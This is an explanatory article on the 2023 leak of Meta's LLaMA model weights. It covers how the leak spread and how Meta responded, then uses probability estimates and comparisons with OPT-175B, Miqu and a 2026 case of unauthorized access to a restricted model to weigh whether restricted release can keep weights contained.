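# The March 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA weights and what it was taken to show about AI security

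## What LLaMA was and why its weights mattered

LLaMA, short for Large Language Model Meta AI, is a family of four language models that Meta announced on 24 February 2023. A language model predicts what comes next in a text, and by repeating the prediction it produces sentences, answers or computer code. Meta gave copies of LLaMA to researchers whose applications it approved, rather than letting the public use it through a website. About a week later someone posted the files on a public torrent, and from then on anyone could download them.

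People who study AI security have argued over the episode ever since, partly because they use it to answer different questions. LLaMA's weights were leaked rather than stolen. A legitimate recipient published them, whereas theft means taking files that the developer was trying to keep from the taker.

### Weights, and why a copy is enough

The files on the torrent held LLaMA's weights, also known as parameters. These are the numbers that make up most of a trained model and determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, a developer runs text through a network and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the predictions improve. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) lists two other things a user needs: the architecture, which is code specifying how the parts of the network connect, and inference code, which runs the finished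 model. Neither is much of an obstacle. A competent programmer can write inference code, or have a chatbot write it, and it need not match the developer's own. Meta had already published LLaMA's inference code openly, but it gave the weights only to approved applicants.

Anyone who obtains a model's weights also avoids the cost of training it, which is far higher than the cost of running it. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), the paper in which Meta's researchers described the models, reports that training the largest one took about 21 days on 2,048 high-end graphics processors. The second-smallest runs on a single such processor. The gap is wider for bigger systems. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), Nevo, who directs a research centre at the policy institute RAND, cited an estimate of $78 million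 for training OpenAI's GPT-4, compared with less than half a cent for generating 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a large model that already exists.

Someone who holds the weights can also change the model's behaviour quickly by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on a small set of examples. In one brief experiment, Touvron and colleagues fine-tuned the largest LLaMA, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic subjects, rose from 63.4% to 68.9%. A holder of the weights can also undo a developer's safeguards, the training or filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. Seger and colleagues give the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose safety filter a user could disable by deleting one line of code. Trained refusals are harder to remove, but fine-tuning can reverse them, and Seger and colleagues judged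 that a graduate-level course in machine learning gives enough knowledge to do it. Teaching a model a new dangerous skill is harder still, because the attacker needs suitable examples as well as computing power.

The developer also cannot take the copies back. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete the files they carry, which deters many casual misusers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A determined person can still find a copy that someone has rehosted or kept on a private disk. A developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and a person exploiting the flaw has good reason not to. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, describe release as one-way, since a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its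 own models, co-wrote that framework, so at least some developers who practise open release agree with its sceptics on this point.

### Who controls what

Developers have three main ways of letting outsiders use a model. Under hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's servers and users send requests over the internet. OpenAI offered GPT-3, its best-known model before ChatGPT, this way. Under restricted release, the developer gives copies of the weights to approved applicants, who accept terms of use. With an open-weight model, the developer itself publishes the weights for anyone to download.

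| | Hosted access | Restricted release | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the weights are | The developer's servers | The developer's servers and every approved applicant's machines | Any machine whose owner downloads them |
| Who chooses the users | The developer | The developer, for the first round of copies | Nobody |
| Who can watch how people use the model | The developer | Each holder, for that holder's copy | Each holder, for that holder's copy |
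| Who can alter the weights or strip safeguards | The developer | Every holder | Every holder |
| What the developer can withdraw | Access itself, at once | Legal permission, but not the files | Legal permission at most |

Hosted access gives the developer the most control. The developer can log requests, limit their number, close accounts and update safeguards for everybody on the same day. Even when customers are allowed to fine-tune the model, the developer can inspect the examples they upload. Users still find prompts that get around a hosted model's safeguards, so controlling the weights does not prevent all misuse.

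Withholding weights hinders research because some work on how models function internally requires them, as Tse and colleagues acknowledge. A hospital or ministry may also need to run a model on its own premises because its data cannot leave them. Restricted release is an attempt to give researchers the weights without giving them to everyone.

Gated downloads are an awkward compromise, because the developer chooses who receives the model but cannot technically control what they do with it. Solaiman (2023), who worked at Hugging Face, made this point in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* the same month Meta announced LLaMA, calling gated downloads "unreliable as a technical mechanism". Researchers share things within their circles, and a developer cannot fully monitor whether an approved user lends out a login or sends the weights to a colleague. Solaiman still considered gating a real,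 though imperfect, barrier to sharing.

### The four models

LLaMA came in four sizes, which Meta labelled 7B, 13B, 33B and 65B. They have 6.7, 13.0, 32.5 and 65.2 billion parameters. These were small by the standards of the time, as GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and Google's PaLM has 540 billion. Yet Touvron and colleagues reported that the 13B model beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks and that the 65B model was competitive with PaLM. On MMLU, LLaMA-13B scored 46.9% and GPT-3 scored 43.9%. The 13B model's lead was often narrow, and GPT-3 scored higher on some tests. Even after fine-tuning, the largest LLaMA trailed an OpenAI model that scored 77.4% on MMLU.

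For a fixed amount of training compute, a fairly large model trained on a moderate amount of text usually performs best. Touvron and colleagues deliberately trained smaller models for longer, on 1 to 1.4 trillion tokens, using more compute in training so that the models would need less to run. They hoped this would let researchers without large computing budgets take part. It also meant that when the weights leaked, a great many people owned hardware that could run them, far more than could have run a leaked PaLM.

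All four were base models, meaning that they had learned to continue text but had no later training to act as polite assistants or refuse requests. Meta AI warned in its *LLaMA Model Card* that the models had not been trained with human feedback and could therefore produce toxic, offensive or false text. The only mitigation the card lists is a training-data filter that favoured web pages resembling Wikipedia and its references. The largest model produced more toxic text than the smallest when Touvron and colleagues gave them prompts asking for polite and respectful completions. On a scale from 0 to 1, average toxicity was 0.141 for the largest model and 0.081 for the smallest.

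The original LLaMA weights had no guardrails added by fine-tuning, so they cannot be evidence of whether such guardrails work. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that one thing people learned from the leak was that these guardrails do not work, but the evidence for that has to come from models that did have safety training.

### The terms of the release

Meta AI's announcement, *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), gave one reason for sharing the weights and another for limiting who got them. It said that few researchers had full access to large language models, and that this held back work on bias, toxicity and false information. Meta said it would license LLaMA for non-commercial research and grant access case by case "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse". Academic researchers could apply, as could people at government and civil society organisations and at industrial laboratories anywhere in the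 world. The announcement did not name a particular misuse that Meta feared.

Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement* allowed an approved user to copy, modify and distribute the software, but only for non-commercial research. It ruled out military work, surveillance and biometric processing. The permission was personal and non-transferable, and Meta could end it at any time. The agreement had no security rules, so a licensee did not have to encrypt the files, limit who inside a laboratory could open them or report a loss. Once an applicant had downloaded the files, Meta's control depended on copyright law and the applicant's good faith.

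### How big the files were

A model's size on disk is its number of parameters multiplied by the space each one takes. Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits (2 bytes), so the largest LLaMA, with 65.2 billion parameters, takes up about 130 gigabytes (GB). The four models together have 117.4 billion parameters and take up about 235 GB.

Users can shrink the files further by quantisation, which stores each weight with less precision. A 4-bit weight has only 16 possible bit patterns, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit weight. The file shrinks to a quarter of its size, but the model loses some accuracy. The smallest LLaMA, with 6.7 billion weights at half a byte each, then needs about 3.4 GB.

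| Model | Parameters (billions) | Size at 2 bytes per parameter | Size at 4 bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 6.7 | 13.4 GB | 3.4 GB |
| 13B | 13.0 | 26.0 GB | 6.5 GB |
| 33B | 32.5 | 65.0 GB | 16.3 GB |
| 65B | 65.2 | 130.4 GB | 32.6 GB |
| All four | 117.4 | 234.8 GB | 58.7 GB |

Real files are slightly larger because the compressed format also stores a scaling factor for each small group of weights. Debian's copy of the documentation for llama.cpp, a free program for running such models on ordinary computers, lists 3.9 GB for the 7B model and 38.5 GB for the 65B model.

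The full set of LLaMA weights, at 235 GB, takes a little over five hours to download over a home connection of 100 megabits per second, and the compressed 7B model takes about five minutes. The full set fits on a cheap portable drive. Seger and colleagues pointed out that model weights usually total less than 256 GB, and that people can share files of that size easily and without trace.

The smallest LLaMA model fits in a laptop's memory as well as on its disk. On 11 March 2023, fifteen days after Meta's announcement, the programmer Simon Willison used llama.cpp to run LLaMA-7B, compressed to a 4 GB file, on a MacBook Pro. He had long hoped to run a model of GPT-3's class on personal hardware (Willison 2023). Today's models are far more capable than LLaMA. The 65B version solved 10.6% of a standard set of school mathematics problems, whereas in 2026 Willison reported that Qwen 3.8, a 27-billion-parameter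 model running on a laptop, could interpret the raw weights of another model.

### Earlier worries, and three lessons

Some people in AI safety were already worried about the security of model weights before 2023. They were less concerned about current models than about later ones that might help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. A careful developer could test such a model, hold it back, or offer it only on its own servers with monitoring and safeguards, but those precautions assume that nobody else has a copy. In 2022, 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with close ties to the field, ran a podcast interview with Nova DasSarma on why information security might be critical to developing AI safely. Nevo later made the case to Rodriguez and Harris that someone who runs stolen weights independently escapes the developer's monitoring and can train the guardrails away, and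 that if the model is good enough to do something terrible, it doesn't matter that the developer has a better one a few months later. Weights had also leaked before LLaMA. Stability AI first offered Stable Diffusion through hosted access in 2022, and Solaiman records that its weights leaked 12 days later, before the company had released them.

After the LLaMA leak, people concerned with AI safety drew three lessons. Some concluded that restricting access fails, and Seger and colleagues cited LLaMA when they told readers to expect frequent leaks. Others saw the weights spread across the internet without any visible disaster and concluded that leaked weights do little harm. A third view, which Nevo's remarks support, is that the leak offers no evidence about deliberate theft by states, because Meta was giving the weights to almost anyone who asked.

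## How the weights got out and what Meta did

The first torrent of LLaMA's weights appeared on 2 March 2023, six days after Meta announced the models. A torrent lets people download files in pieces from one another's computers, so there is no central copy for a company to delete. Over the next three weeks Meta shut off a download link, asked for the removal of copies on a hosting site and filed a copyright notice against a download script, but none of these steps affected the torrent.

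| Date (2023) | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Meta announces LLaMA and invites researchers to apply for the weights |
| 2 March | A user called "llamanon" posts a torrent on 4chan, an anonymous message board |
| 3 March | Someone proposes adding the torrent link to Meta's own page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code |
| 4 March | Someone else proposes adding links to copies on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models |
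| Night of 4–5 March | Shawn Presser, an independent researcher, publicises a working link to Meta's own server. Meta shuts it off, and Presser sets up a replacement |
| 6 March | Meta asks for the removal of the Hugging Face copies |
| 7–8 March | News outlets publish Meta's statements |
| 20 March | A firm acting for Meta sends GitHub a copyright notice against Presser's download script |
| 21 March | GitHub publishes the notice, which it applied to 403 projects |

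### The application form

Meta put LLaMA's code on GitHub with instructions for getting the weights. Applicants filled in a Google form and waited for approval. According to the instructions, approved applicants would get an email with a "signed" link, a web address containing a code that the server accepts as proof of permission. They then pasted the link into a short download script and ran it. A signed link works for anyone who has it, because the server checks the code and not the person using it.

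The form had a required field for previous related publications, so Meta apparently meant to look at applicants' research records. One applicant later recalled, in an online discussion of the leak, writing "None" in that field and still receiving the weights very quickly. A Hugging Face page, *LLaMA is a model reserved for research*, carries what appears to be the form's introduction. The introduction promises a review of the applicant's "use case" and says the answers will be used only to assess eligibility. It includes no question about how the applicant would store the files or who else could open them.

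Meta turned some applicants down, contrary to the common description of it as handing the weights to anyone who asked. 80 Level's *Meta's AI Language Model LLaMA Gets Leaked* reported that many people, including industry researchers and well-known AI enthusiasts, said Meta had declined their applications for no apparent reason. It's hard to work out what rule the reviewers followed. They may have favoured university addresses, or they may just have been hurried and inconsistent. A handful of online comments can't settle the question, since people who got a surprising answer were the most likely to post.

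Meta also did not say how many people it had approved, either in its announcement or in its March statements to reporters. What we can learn from the leak depends heavily on that number. If Meta had sent out 50 links, one leaker would suggest that researchers are rather bad at keeping a model to themselves. One leaker among 5,000 recipients would suggest that nearly all of them kept to the terms and that the scheme failed anyway, because a single breach was enough.

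### The torrent

Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* gives the most precise account of the first post, placing it at around 9:45 pm Indian time on a Thursday, which was 2 March. llamanon posted on 4chan's technology board, in a long-running thread where users tested new chatbots' role-playing abilities.

The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*, the most widely cited news report on the leak, gives the date as 3 March. The Verge probably used the day the link reached people outside 4chan, since it appeared on GitHub on 3 March. Time zones don't explain the difference, because at 9:45 pm in India it was still 2 March in London and New York. For the leak itself, 2 March is the better date because it comes with a time of day and a named thread.

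Someone posted the link on GitHub in a pull request, a public proposal to edit a project, which the project's owner can accept or reject. The request, titled "save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently", would have added the torrent link next to Meta's application form. Analytics India Magazine took this as a dig at the application process. Amjad Masad, chief executive of the software company Replit, drew attention to the request.

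80 Level's claim that the leaker opened the pull request is doubtful. The same article attributes the phrase "a minimal, hackable, and readable example" to the leaker, but it comes from Meta's own instructions for the project. Anyone who had seen the 4chan thread could have opened the request, and no other evidence connects the person who did to llamanon.

The files were genuine. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, compared the leaked version with the one Meta was distributing and told The Verge that they matched. Analytics India Magazine mentions only the smallest and largest models, 7B and 65B, but probably meant the whole range. The torrent that Presser checked two days later held all four models.

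### The leaker's own download link

Presser gave The Verge a long interview on 6 March and later published the transcript under the username shawwn (2023). The transcript is the fullest first-hand account of how the weights spread, but Presser got involved only after the torrent was up and had no direct knowledge of who made it.

Presser wanted to try LLaMA and started downloading the torrent, which the software estimated would take more than 16 hours. Rather than wait, Presser looked through the files that had already arrived and found a working link to Meta's server, the personal link that Meta had emailed to the leaker.

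The link probably got there through carelessness. Meta's download script has a blank line near the top where, according to a comment, the user should put the link from the email. A recipient who filled in that line, ran the script and shared the whole folder would share the link along with the weights. One link was enough to download every file, because the script inserted each file's name into it in turn.

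Through this link, Meta's server sent Presser the files at up to 220 megabytes (MB) a second, and within about half an hour Presser was experimenting with the model. Presser then posted about it on Twitter and published a script on GitHub that used the link. At 2:43 am US Central time (12:43 am in California), Presser wrote in the notes accompanying the script (shawwn, *llama-dl*) that Facebook had closed the link. The dates in the notes suggest this was early on Sunday 5 March. The link had stayed open for about two hours after Presser publicised it.

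Presser was at a party with friends and at first gave up. Storage companies normally charge for each gigabyte that leaves their servers, so a popular download of this size can cost its host thousands of dollars. But Cloudflare, an internet services company, had launched a storage service called R2 with no such charge. Presser went down to the basement, copied the files to R2 and changed the script to fetch them from there. According to the notes, the mirror was ready at 3:58 am, 75 minutes after the entry about the closed link, though Presser told The Verge it had taken 90 minutes. The tweet announcing the mirror got more than 140,000 views within a couple of days. Presser assumed that thousands of people had downloaded the models from it but gave no count.

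Presser timed two of the routes for downloading the full 235 GB, and simple division gives the rest.

| Route | Speed | Time for all four models |
|---|---|---|
| Leaker's link, at its peak speed | 220 MB/s | About 18 minutes |
| Leaker's link, Presser's timed run | About 200 MB/s | 19 minutes 21 seconds |
| Presser's mirror, timed run | 40 MB/s | 98 minutes |
| Torrent, at the speed Presser noted on 4 March | 11 MB/s | About 6 hours |
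| Torrent, as Presser recalled it to The Verge | About 4 MB/s (implied) | More than 16 hours |

The two torrent figures may both be right. A torrent's speed depends on how many people are sharing the files at that moment, so Presser could easily have seen 4 MB/s at one point and 11 MB/s at another. Either way, Meta's server was by far the fastest source of the leaked weights while the link worked. Presser also checked that the download from Meta's server was genuine by loading it into a torrent program, which compares each piece of a file with a fingerprint stored in the torrent. The program accepted all the files at once.

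The link had been in a public torrent since 2 March and kept working for about 64 hours after the leak. Presser was shocked that it still worked and that nobody else seemed to have noticed. Meta's March statements do not mention the link, so the reason for the delay can only be inferred. The most likely explanation is that nobody at Meta had looked inside the torrent, and that the company acted once a viral tweet or a surge of traffic on one person's link made the problem obvious.

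### Whether Meta traced the leaker

The link in the torrent gave Meta a good lead. Presser supposed that the company kept a list of the links it had sent and could search it for this one, and told The Verge, "I'd be shocked if they don't simply go through that list". Presser did not think that the leaker worked at Meta, because the company was emailing links to outsiders and one of them could have shared the files. Presser had no inside knowledge of the application process and was reasoning from how it looked from outside.

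Analytics India Magazine reported instead that the leaked model contained a unique code that Meta had put there to catch leakers. The code was probably just the link. If Meta had hidden a different mark in each recipient's copy of the weights, Di Ferrante's comparison should have found a mismatch, unless the check was rough.

Meta probably learned whose link was in the torrent, because it had to identify that link to shut it off individually. But it could also have cancelled a whole batch of links without looking anyone up. Even the approved applicant's name would not have proved who llamanon was, since the applicant might have shared the folder with a colleague or applied under a false name.

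There is no public sign that Meta took action against the leaker. Several days after the leak, Analytics India Magazine had seen none, and the torrent was still available. Meta's statements do not mention an investigation. Its copyright notice of 20 March concerns Presser's script and does not mention the person who first posted the weights.

Meta had legal grounds to act against the leaker. Any breach of the licence automatically ended the recipient's permission, and the recipient had to cover Meta's resulting losses. But the licence also let recipients distribute the software for their own non-commercial research, so a leaker could have argued that it allowed the torrent. The argument looks weak, since the permission was personal and non-transferable, and it is hard to see how posting the files on 4chan served anybody's own research. Meta may have dealt with the person privately, or decided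 that suing a researcher would look bad. Presser expected such concerns to protect at least the people who merely used the link, and wrote that Facebook would risk its reputation in machine learning by pursuing them.

### The takedowns

Meta made its first removal requests on 6 March, for copies on Hugging Face. Cox's Vice article *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quoted a notice that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, had made public. According to the notice, Meta had asked for a "published model" to be removed as an unauthorised distribution of its property. Delangue warned users not to upload LLaMA's weights.

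Cox described the notice as coming from GitHub, which looks like a mistake. Delangue runs Hugging Face, where people publish models, and the pull request of 4 March had pointed to copies on that site. Hugging Face complied and took the copies down.

Two weeks later Meta asked GitHub to remove Presser's script. OpSec Online, a firm acting for Meta, sent the *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated 20 March. American copyright law protects a website from liability for what its users post if it removes the material promptly after such a notice, so sites usually comply without waiting for a court. GitHub published the notice the next day.

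Presser's project contained a script for downloading LLaMA, not the weights themselves. The notice covered the script by objecting to "hosting and/or facilitating the downloading" of Meta's property. It also extended to forks, the copies of a project that other GitHub users make under their own accounts. OpSec had looked at some of the forks and stated that all or most infringed as much as the original. Because there were more than 100 forks, GitHub applied the notice to all 403 projects, including Presser's. Meta had also asked GitHub to take "appropriate actions" against the account holder. Any action GitHub took was not permanent, because Presser's account still carried the interview transcript in June 2024.

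The notice had little practical effect. By 20 March the mirror had been up for 15 days and the torrent for 18, and anyone who had finished downloading the files kept them. The notice made the script harder to find for people who had not yet heard of it, but anyone who already had the script could still use it as long as the Cloudflare copy stayed online.

The notice also depended on a company being able to own copyright in model weights, which was legally unsettled. One critic posted a draft reply arguing that numbers learned from public text are nobody's creative work. Others saw a double standard. A later Business Insider report by Kali Hays, summarised in Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, contrasted Meta's use of copyright to protect its own model with the company's arguments about copyright elsewhere.

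### What Meta said, and whether it expected the leak

Meta did not fully confirm the leak in March. It refused to tell The Verge whether the files were authentic or where they had come from. A spokesperson told Cox that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", although by then anyone with a torrent program could download the files. The spokesperson added, "we believe the current release strategy allows us to balance responsibility and openness". Joelle Pineau, managing director of Meta AI, used much the same words in a press statement.

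Meta also said it would continue open research, according to Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (2023). But Stella Biderman, director of the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, told The Verge that the leak would probably damage trust between companies like Meta and the academics they share research with, and make future releases harder.

Meta's calm response encouraged a theory that it had expected the leak, or even wanted it. In the discussion where the applicant described writing "None", one person said that LLaMA had leaked "by design", because the way Meta distributed the weights made a leak inevitable. Another wondered whether the leak was a marketing stunt. But Meta could have expected a leak and accepted the risk without wanting one.

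Some evidence for the theory comes from how Meta described the release. Meta AI announced that it was "publicly releasing" LLaMA, but the same post limited access to approved applicants. Guillaume Lample, one of the model's creators, tweeted that the weights were "open and available". Marginal Revolution's *New Facebook/Meta LLMs* (2023) reproduced his tweet under a more accurate headline, which said that researchers could apply for access. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in a Facebook post, quoted in BigDATAwire's *Meta Releases LLaMA Foundation Language Models to Researchers* (2023), that Meta was "committed to this open model of research", but he promised the model only to the research community.

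Meta also had something to gain from a leak because, as The Verge pointed out, the company benefits when outsiders find and fix problems in its systems, and a leak brings in many more outsiders. Meta also approved access for at least one person with no publications, set no security rules, left the leaker's link working for 64 hours and took no visible action against the leaker.

If Meta had wanted everyone to have LLaMA, it would have had no reason to turn applicants away, and it could have published the weights itself and avoided the embarrassment. It also shut off the link in the middle of a Saturday night, California time, two hours after the link became popular, and then filed takedown notices against copies on Hugging Face and GitHub. These last two actions weaken the theory that Meta welcomed the leak but don't refute it, because a company that secretly welcomed the leak might still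 have filed the notices to protect its legal claim to the model and closed the link to avoid paying for strangers' downloads.

Meta also had some reason from experience to think the form would work. The spokesperson told Cox that the company had shared LLaMA in the same way as its earlier large language models. One of these, OPT-175B, was also available only on request, and one person discussing the LLaMA leak noted that it had not leaked. But OPT-175B was a poor guide to what would happen with LLaMA, because far more people had a reason to want LLaMA and a machine that could run it. According to Lample, the 13B LLaMA beat OPT on most benchmarks at less than a tenth of the size.

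The evidence suggests that Meta was more likely casual about the risk of a leak than hoping for one. It sent copies to an unknown number of people based on a web form, in the same month that Solaiman publicly called gated downloads unreliable. Meta could have foreseen that somebody would pass the files on, but no internal document or account from a Meta employee has shown that anyone there intended the leak.

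## Whether restricted access fails: LLaMA compared with other releases

Meta limited LLaMA to approved researchers, but the weights leaked after six days. Many people concluded that restricting access had failed, but they meant quite different things by that.

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, wrote in its May 2023 newsletter that "we don't yet have good ways to share AI models securely". It treated LLaMA as a case of gradual rollout, in which a developer gives a model to academics and officials before anonymous internet users get it. The Center also proposed technical fixes, so it was criticizing the methods available in 2023 rather than restricted access itself.

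Jeffrey Ladish, who had helped build Anthropic's information security team, told Filan in *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish* that the leak was "pretty predictable", because somebody among thousands of researchers was likely to pass the files on. He thought Meta probably knew this and went ahead anyway.

The news site The Decoder went much further. Its article *Meta's LLaMA leak* calls secure deployment "more of a pipe dream" and says that people who think responsible deployment has already failed "may have a good case". It argues that a technology gets out once it exists, whatever its developers intend. Yet it also credits OpenAI with having managed its releases successfully so far by keeping GPT-3 and ChatGPT on its own servers. If that is right, the leak exposed a weakness in handing out copies of a model, which doesn't show that secure deployment in general is unachievable.

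### The chance that somebody leaks

Elementary probability makes Ladish's argument more exact. Suppose that *n* people hold copies of the weights, and that each has a probability *p* of publishing them while secrecy still matters. A single holder keeps the copy private with probability 1 − *p*. If the holders decide independently, the probability that all of them keep it private is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The probability of at least one leak is whatever remains:

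P(at least one leak) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Nevo used this arithmetic to warn AI companies about their own staff. In an example Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris, a chief executive is 98% confident in each of 50 employees. The chance that all 50 are trustworthy is 0.98^50, or about 36%, which leaves a 64% chance of a leak. Nevo doubted that any chief executive knows 50 people that well, since outsiders have a reason to bribe or extort employees for weights worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Yet Nevo said in 2024 that hundreds of people had access to the weights at the companies that took security most seriously.

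For LLaMA, the number of recipients and the chance that each would leak the weights are both guesses. Meta has not said how many people received the weights, and Ladish mentioned "thousands" only in passing. If 3,000 people each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak would be about 95%.

| Chance that each holder leaks | 50 holders | 668 holders | 3,000 holders |
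|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 6.5% | 25.9% |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 48.7% | 95.0% |
| 1% | 39.5% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 2% | 63.6% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

(The figure of 668 comes from OPT-175B, an earlier Meta model discussed below.)

Vetting can't do much to prevent a leak when there are 3,000 recipients. To bring the risk of a leak down to 5%, Meta would have needed recipients who each had less than a 1 in 58,000 chance of leaking the weights, and a web form can't establish that about a stranger. With 50 recipients, a 1 in 1,000 chance for each would have been low enough.

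If 3,000 people had the weights, a leak was almost certain whether the typical researcher had a 0.1% or a 5% chance of leaking them, so the leak would be weak evidence about how trustworthy researchers are. But fewer people may have had access than Ladish supposed. Whoever made the first torrent must have received a link to the weights by 2 March, less than a week after Meta began taking applications.

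### Shared temptations and unequal motives

Holders' decisions about whether to leak a model are correlated, because they all depend on how desirable the model is. People rarely leak a model that few others want, but when a model is in demand, all of its holders are likely to have friends asking for it.

Uncertainty about a model's appeal lowers the risk of a leak for a given average *p*, the chance that any one holder leaks the weights. If LLaMA had an even chance of turning out dull, with *p* at 0.01%, or exciting, with *p* at 0.19%, the average would still be 0.1%. With 3,000 holders, the chance of a leak would be 26% in the dull case and 99.7% in the exciting one, for an average of 63% rather than 95%. So a developer who doesn't yet know how popular a model will be should expect a somewhat lower risk than the simple formula gives. Once the model is popular, the average no longer applies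 and the developer should expect a leak.

Sharing within laboratories, by contrast, makes a leak more likely. If each of 668 recipients lets four colleagues use the files, 3,340 people have them. If each person has a 0.1% chance of leaking the files, the chance of at least one leak rises from 49% to 96%.

People also differ in how likely they are to leak. If 2,990 of the 3,000 recipients would never leak and the other ten each have a 30% chance of doing so, the average is again 0.1%, and the chance of a leak is 97%, slightly higher than if everyone were equally likely to leak. But it now matters whom the developer turns away, because refusing those ten removes the risk, while cutting the list in half at random only lowers it to about 80%. Meta's reviewers showed little sign that they could identify such people, since they approved an applicant with no publications and rejected some industry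 researchers.

Nevo's 2% also doesn't apply to LLaMA, because the leaker's incentives were different. An employee who steals a leading company's weights could be paid a fortune and could also lose their career, while LLaMA's leaker had little to gain and apparently risked little. Rodriguez suggested in the interview that people in this position just want to put the weights online and don't expect serious repercussions.

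The 2% figure looks too high even for employees, at least as a chance of *publishing* the weights. If 300 people at one company each had a 2% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is 99.8%, and several companies had staff lists of about that length. Yet when Rodriguez asked about leaks in 2024, Nevo named only two, LLaMA and a Mistral model called Miqu, and both seem to have come from outside recipients. This record is much weaker evidence about theft, because it would not include an employee who secretly sold the weights to one buyer.

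### OPT-175B, which hardly anyone wanted

Meta had tried the same kind of release with OPT-175B, which it announced in May 2022, nine months before LLaMA. The model had as many parameters as GPT-3 and, according to the newsletter article *GPT-Free*, comparable accuracy. Meta offered it to academic, government, civil society and industry researchers under a non-commercial licence, giving the same reason as it later gave for LLaMA.

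Meta did publish figures this time, in *Applications of Meta's OPT-175B* (26 July 2022), which reports more than 4,500 requests for access. Meta had granted access to 668 "entities" in 49 countries, including about 300 universities and 80 industry laboratories. That was about 15% of those who had asked, although Meta was widening access gradually and may have approved others later. Staff checked each request by hand and gave priority to applicants who linked to earlier publications, wrote from a matching institutional address and described their plans in detail.

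OPT-175B had apparently still not leaked when LLaMA did, but that is weaker evidence for restricted release than it sounds. If each of 668 holders has a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights, there is a 51% chance that none of them does, so Meta may have been lucky. The record counts against high values of *p*, the chance that any one holder leaks. If *p* were 0.45%, the chance of no leak would be only one in 20, and at Nevo's 2% it would be about one in 700,000.

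By autumn 2023 at the latest, the Hugging Face user Neko-Institute-of-Science had publicly posted a converted copy of the OPT-175B weights as *OPT-175B-NumPy*. It isn't clear that this breached the licence. The text reproduced by ScanCode LicenseDB allowed holders to "reproduce, distribute" the model for research, and the uploader included a copy of the licence with the files. But the permission was non-transferable, and the uploader did not say how they had obtained the weights.

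Hardly anybody noticed the download page for OPT-175B, which had six likes a year later. The size of the download can't be the main reason. At two bytes per parameter, OPT-175B takes up 350 GB, about 50% more than the four LLaMA models combined, and people managed to download those.

The difficulty with OPT-175B was running it. In a note on Hugging Face's *OPT 175B NumPy*, the uploader describes using about 600 GB of hard disk as a very slow substitute for memory just to convert the files. *FlexGen* (Sheng, 2023) presented a system that could run OPT-175B on a single graphics processor with 16 GB of memory, and reported reaching one token per second for the first time. The system did this by working on 144 texts at once, so each text gained a token only about every two and a half minutes.

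Few people had much reason to put up with this once they could get LLaMA-13B, which was far smaller and usually better. Meta had also published smaller OPT models, with up to 30 billion parameters, for anyone to download, so a hobbyist could experiment with OPT in 2022 without asking a researcher to break any rules.

Low demand probably explains better than Meta's stricter screening why OPT-175B had no known leak in its first months, but the screening may have helped, and two models are too few to separate the causes. The lack of interest in the public copy also suggests low demand, but this evidence is imperfect because by the time many people could have found that copy, they could also get LLaMA.

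### Miqu, leaked by a customer's employee

In early 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a language model called Miqu to Hugging Face. It appeared to come from Mistral, a French company that publishes its smaller models and charges for use of its larger ones. Some users suspected that Mistral had leaked it for publicity.

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, gave a different explanation. VentureBeat quoted him as saying that an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked an old model that Mistral had "distributed quite openly". He said Mistral had retrained it from Llama 2, the openly published successor to LLaMA, to start working quickly with a few selected customers. Although Miqu was old by Mistral's standards, The Decoder reported that it beat every language model except GPT-4 in one benchmark.

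Miqu leaked even though Mistral had shared it with only a few business customers, rather than opening applications to researchers worldwide as Meta had with LLaMA. If 100 people at those companies could reach the weights and each had a 0.1% chance of leaking them, the chance of a leak was only about 10%. Mistral may have been unlucky, or many more people may have had access or been more inclined to share. Even when a developer chooses only a handful of companies, many people may have access, since each company decides which of its employees can open the files.

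Mensch also said that the leaked copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that identifies a file's origin. The watermark may have helped Mistral trace the copy to a customer, though Mensch did not say so. It did not stop the employee from leaking the model. Mistral's public reaction was mild. According to Nevo, Mensch jokingly suggested on the uploader's page that the uploader consider giving credit.

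### Claude Mythos Preview, where no weights got out

Hosted access can also fail. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it considered capable of enabling dangerous cyberattacks. It planned to let only a limited number of companies test the model.

A handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model on the day it was announced, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (21 April 2026). Bloomberg cited documents and an unnamed person familiar with the matter, and said the group had been using Mythos regularly. One member was a third-party contractor, according to Fortune (2026). The group found the model by guessing its web address, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

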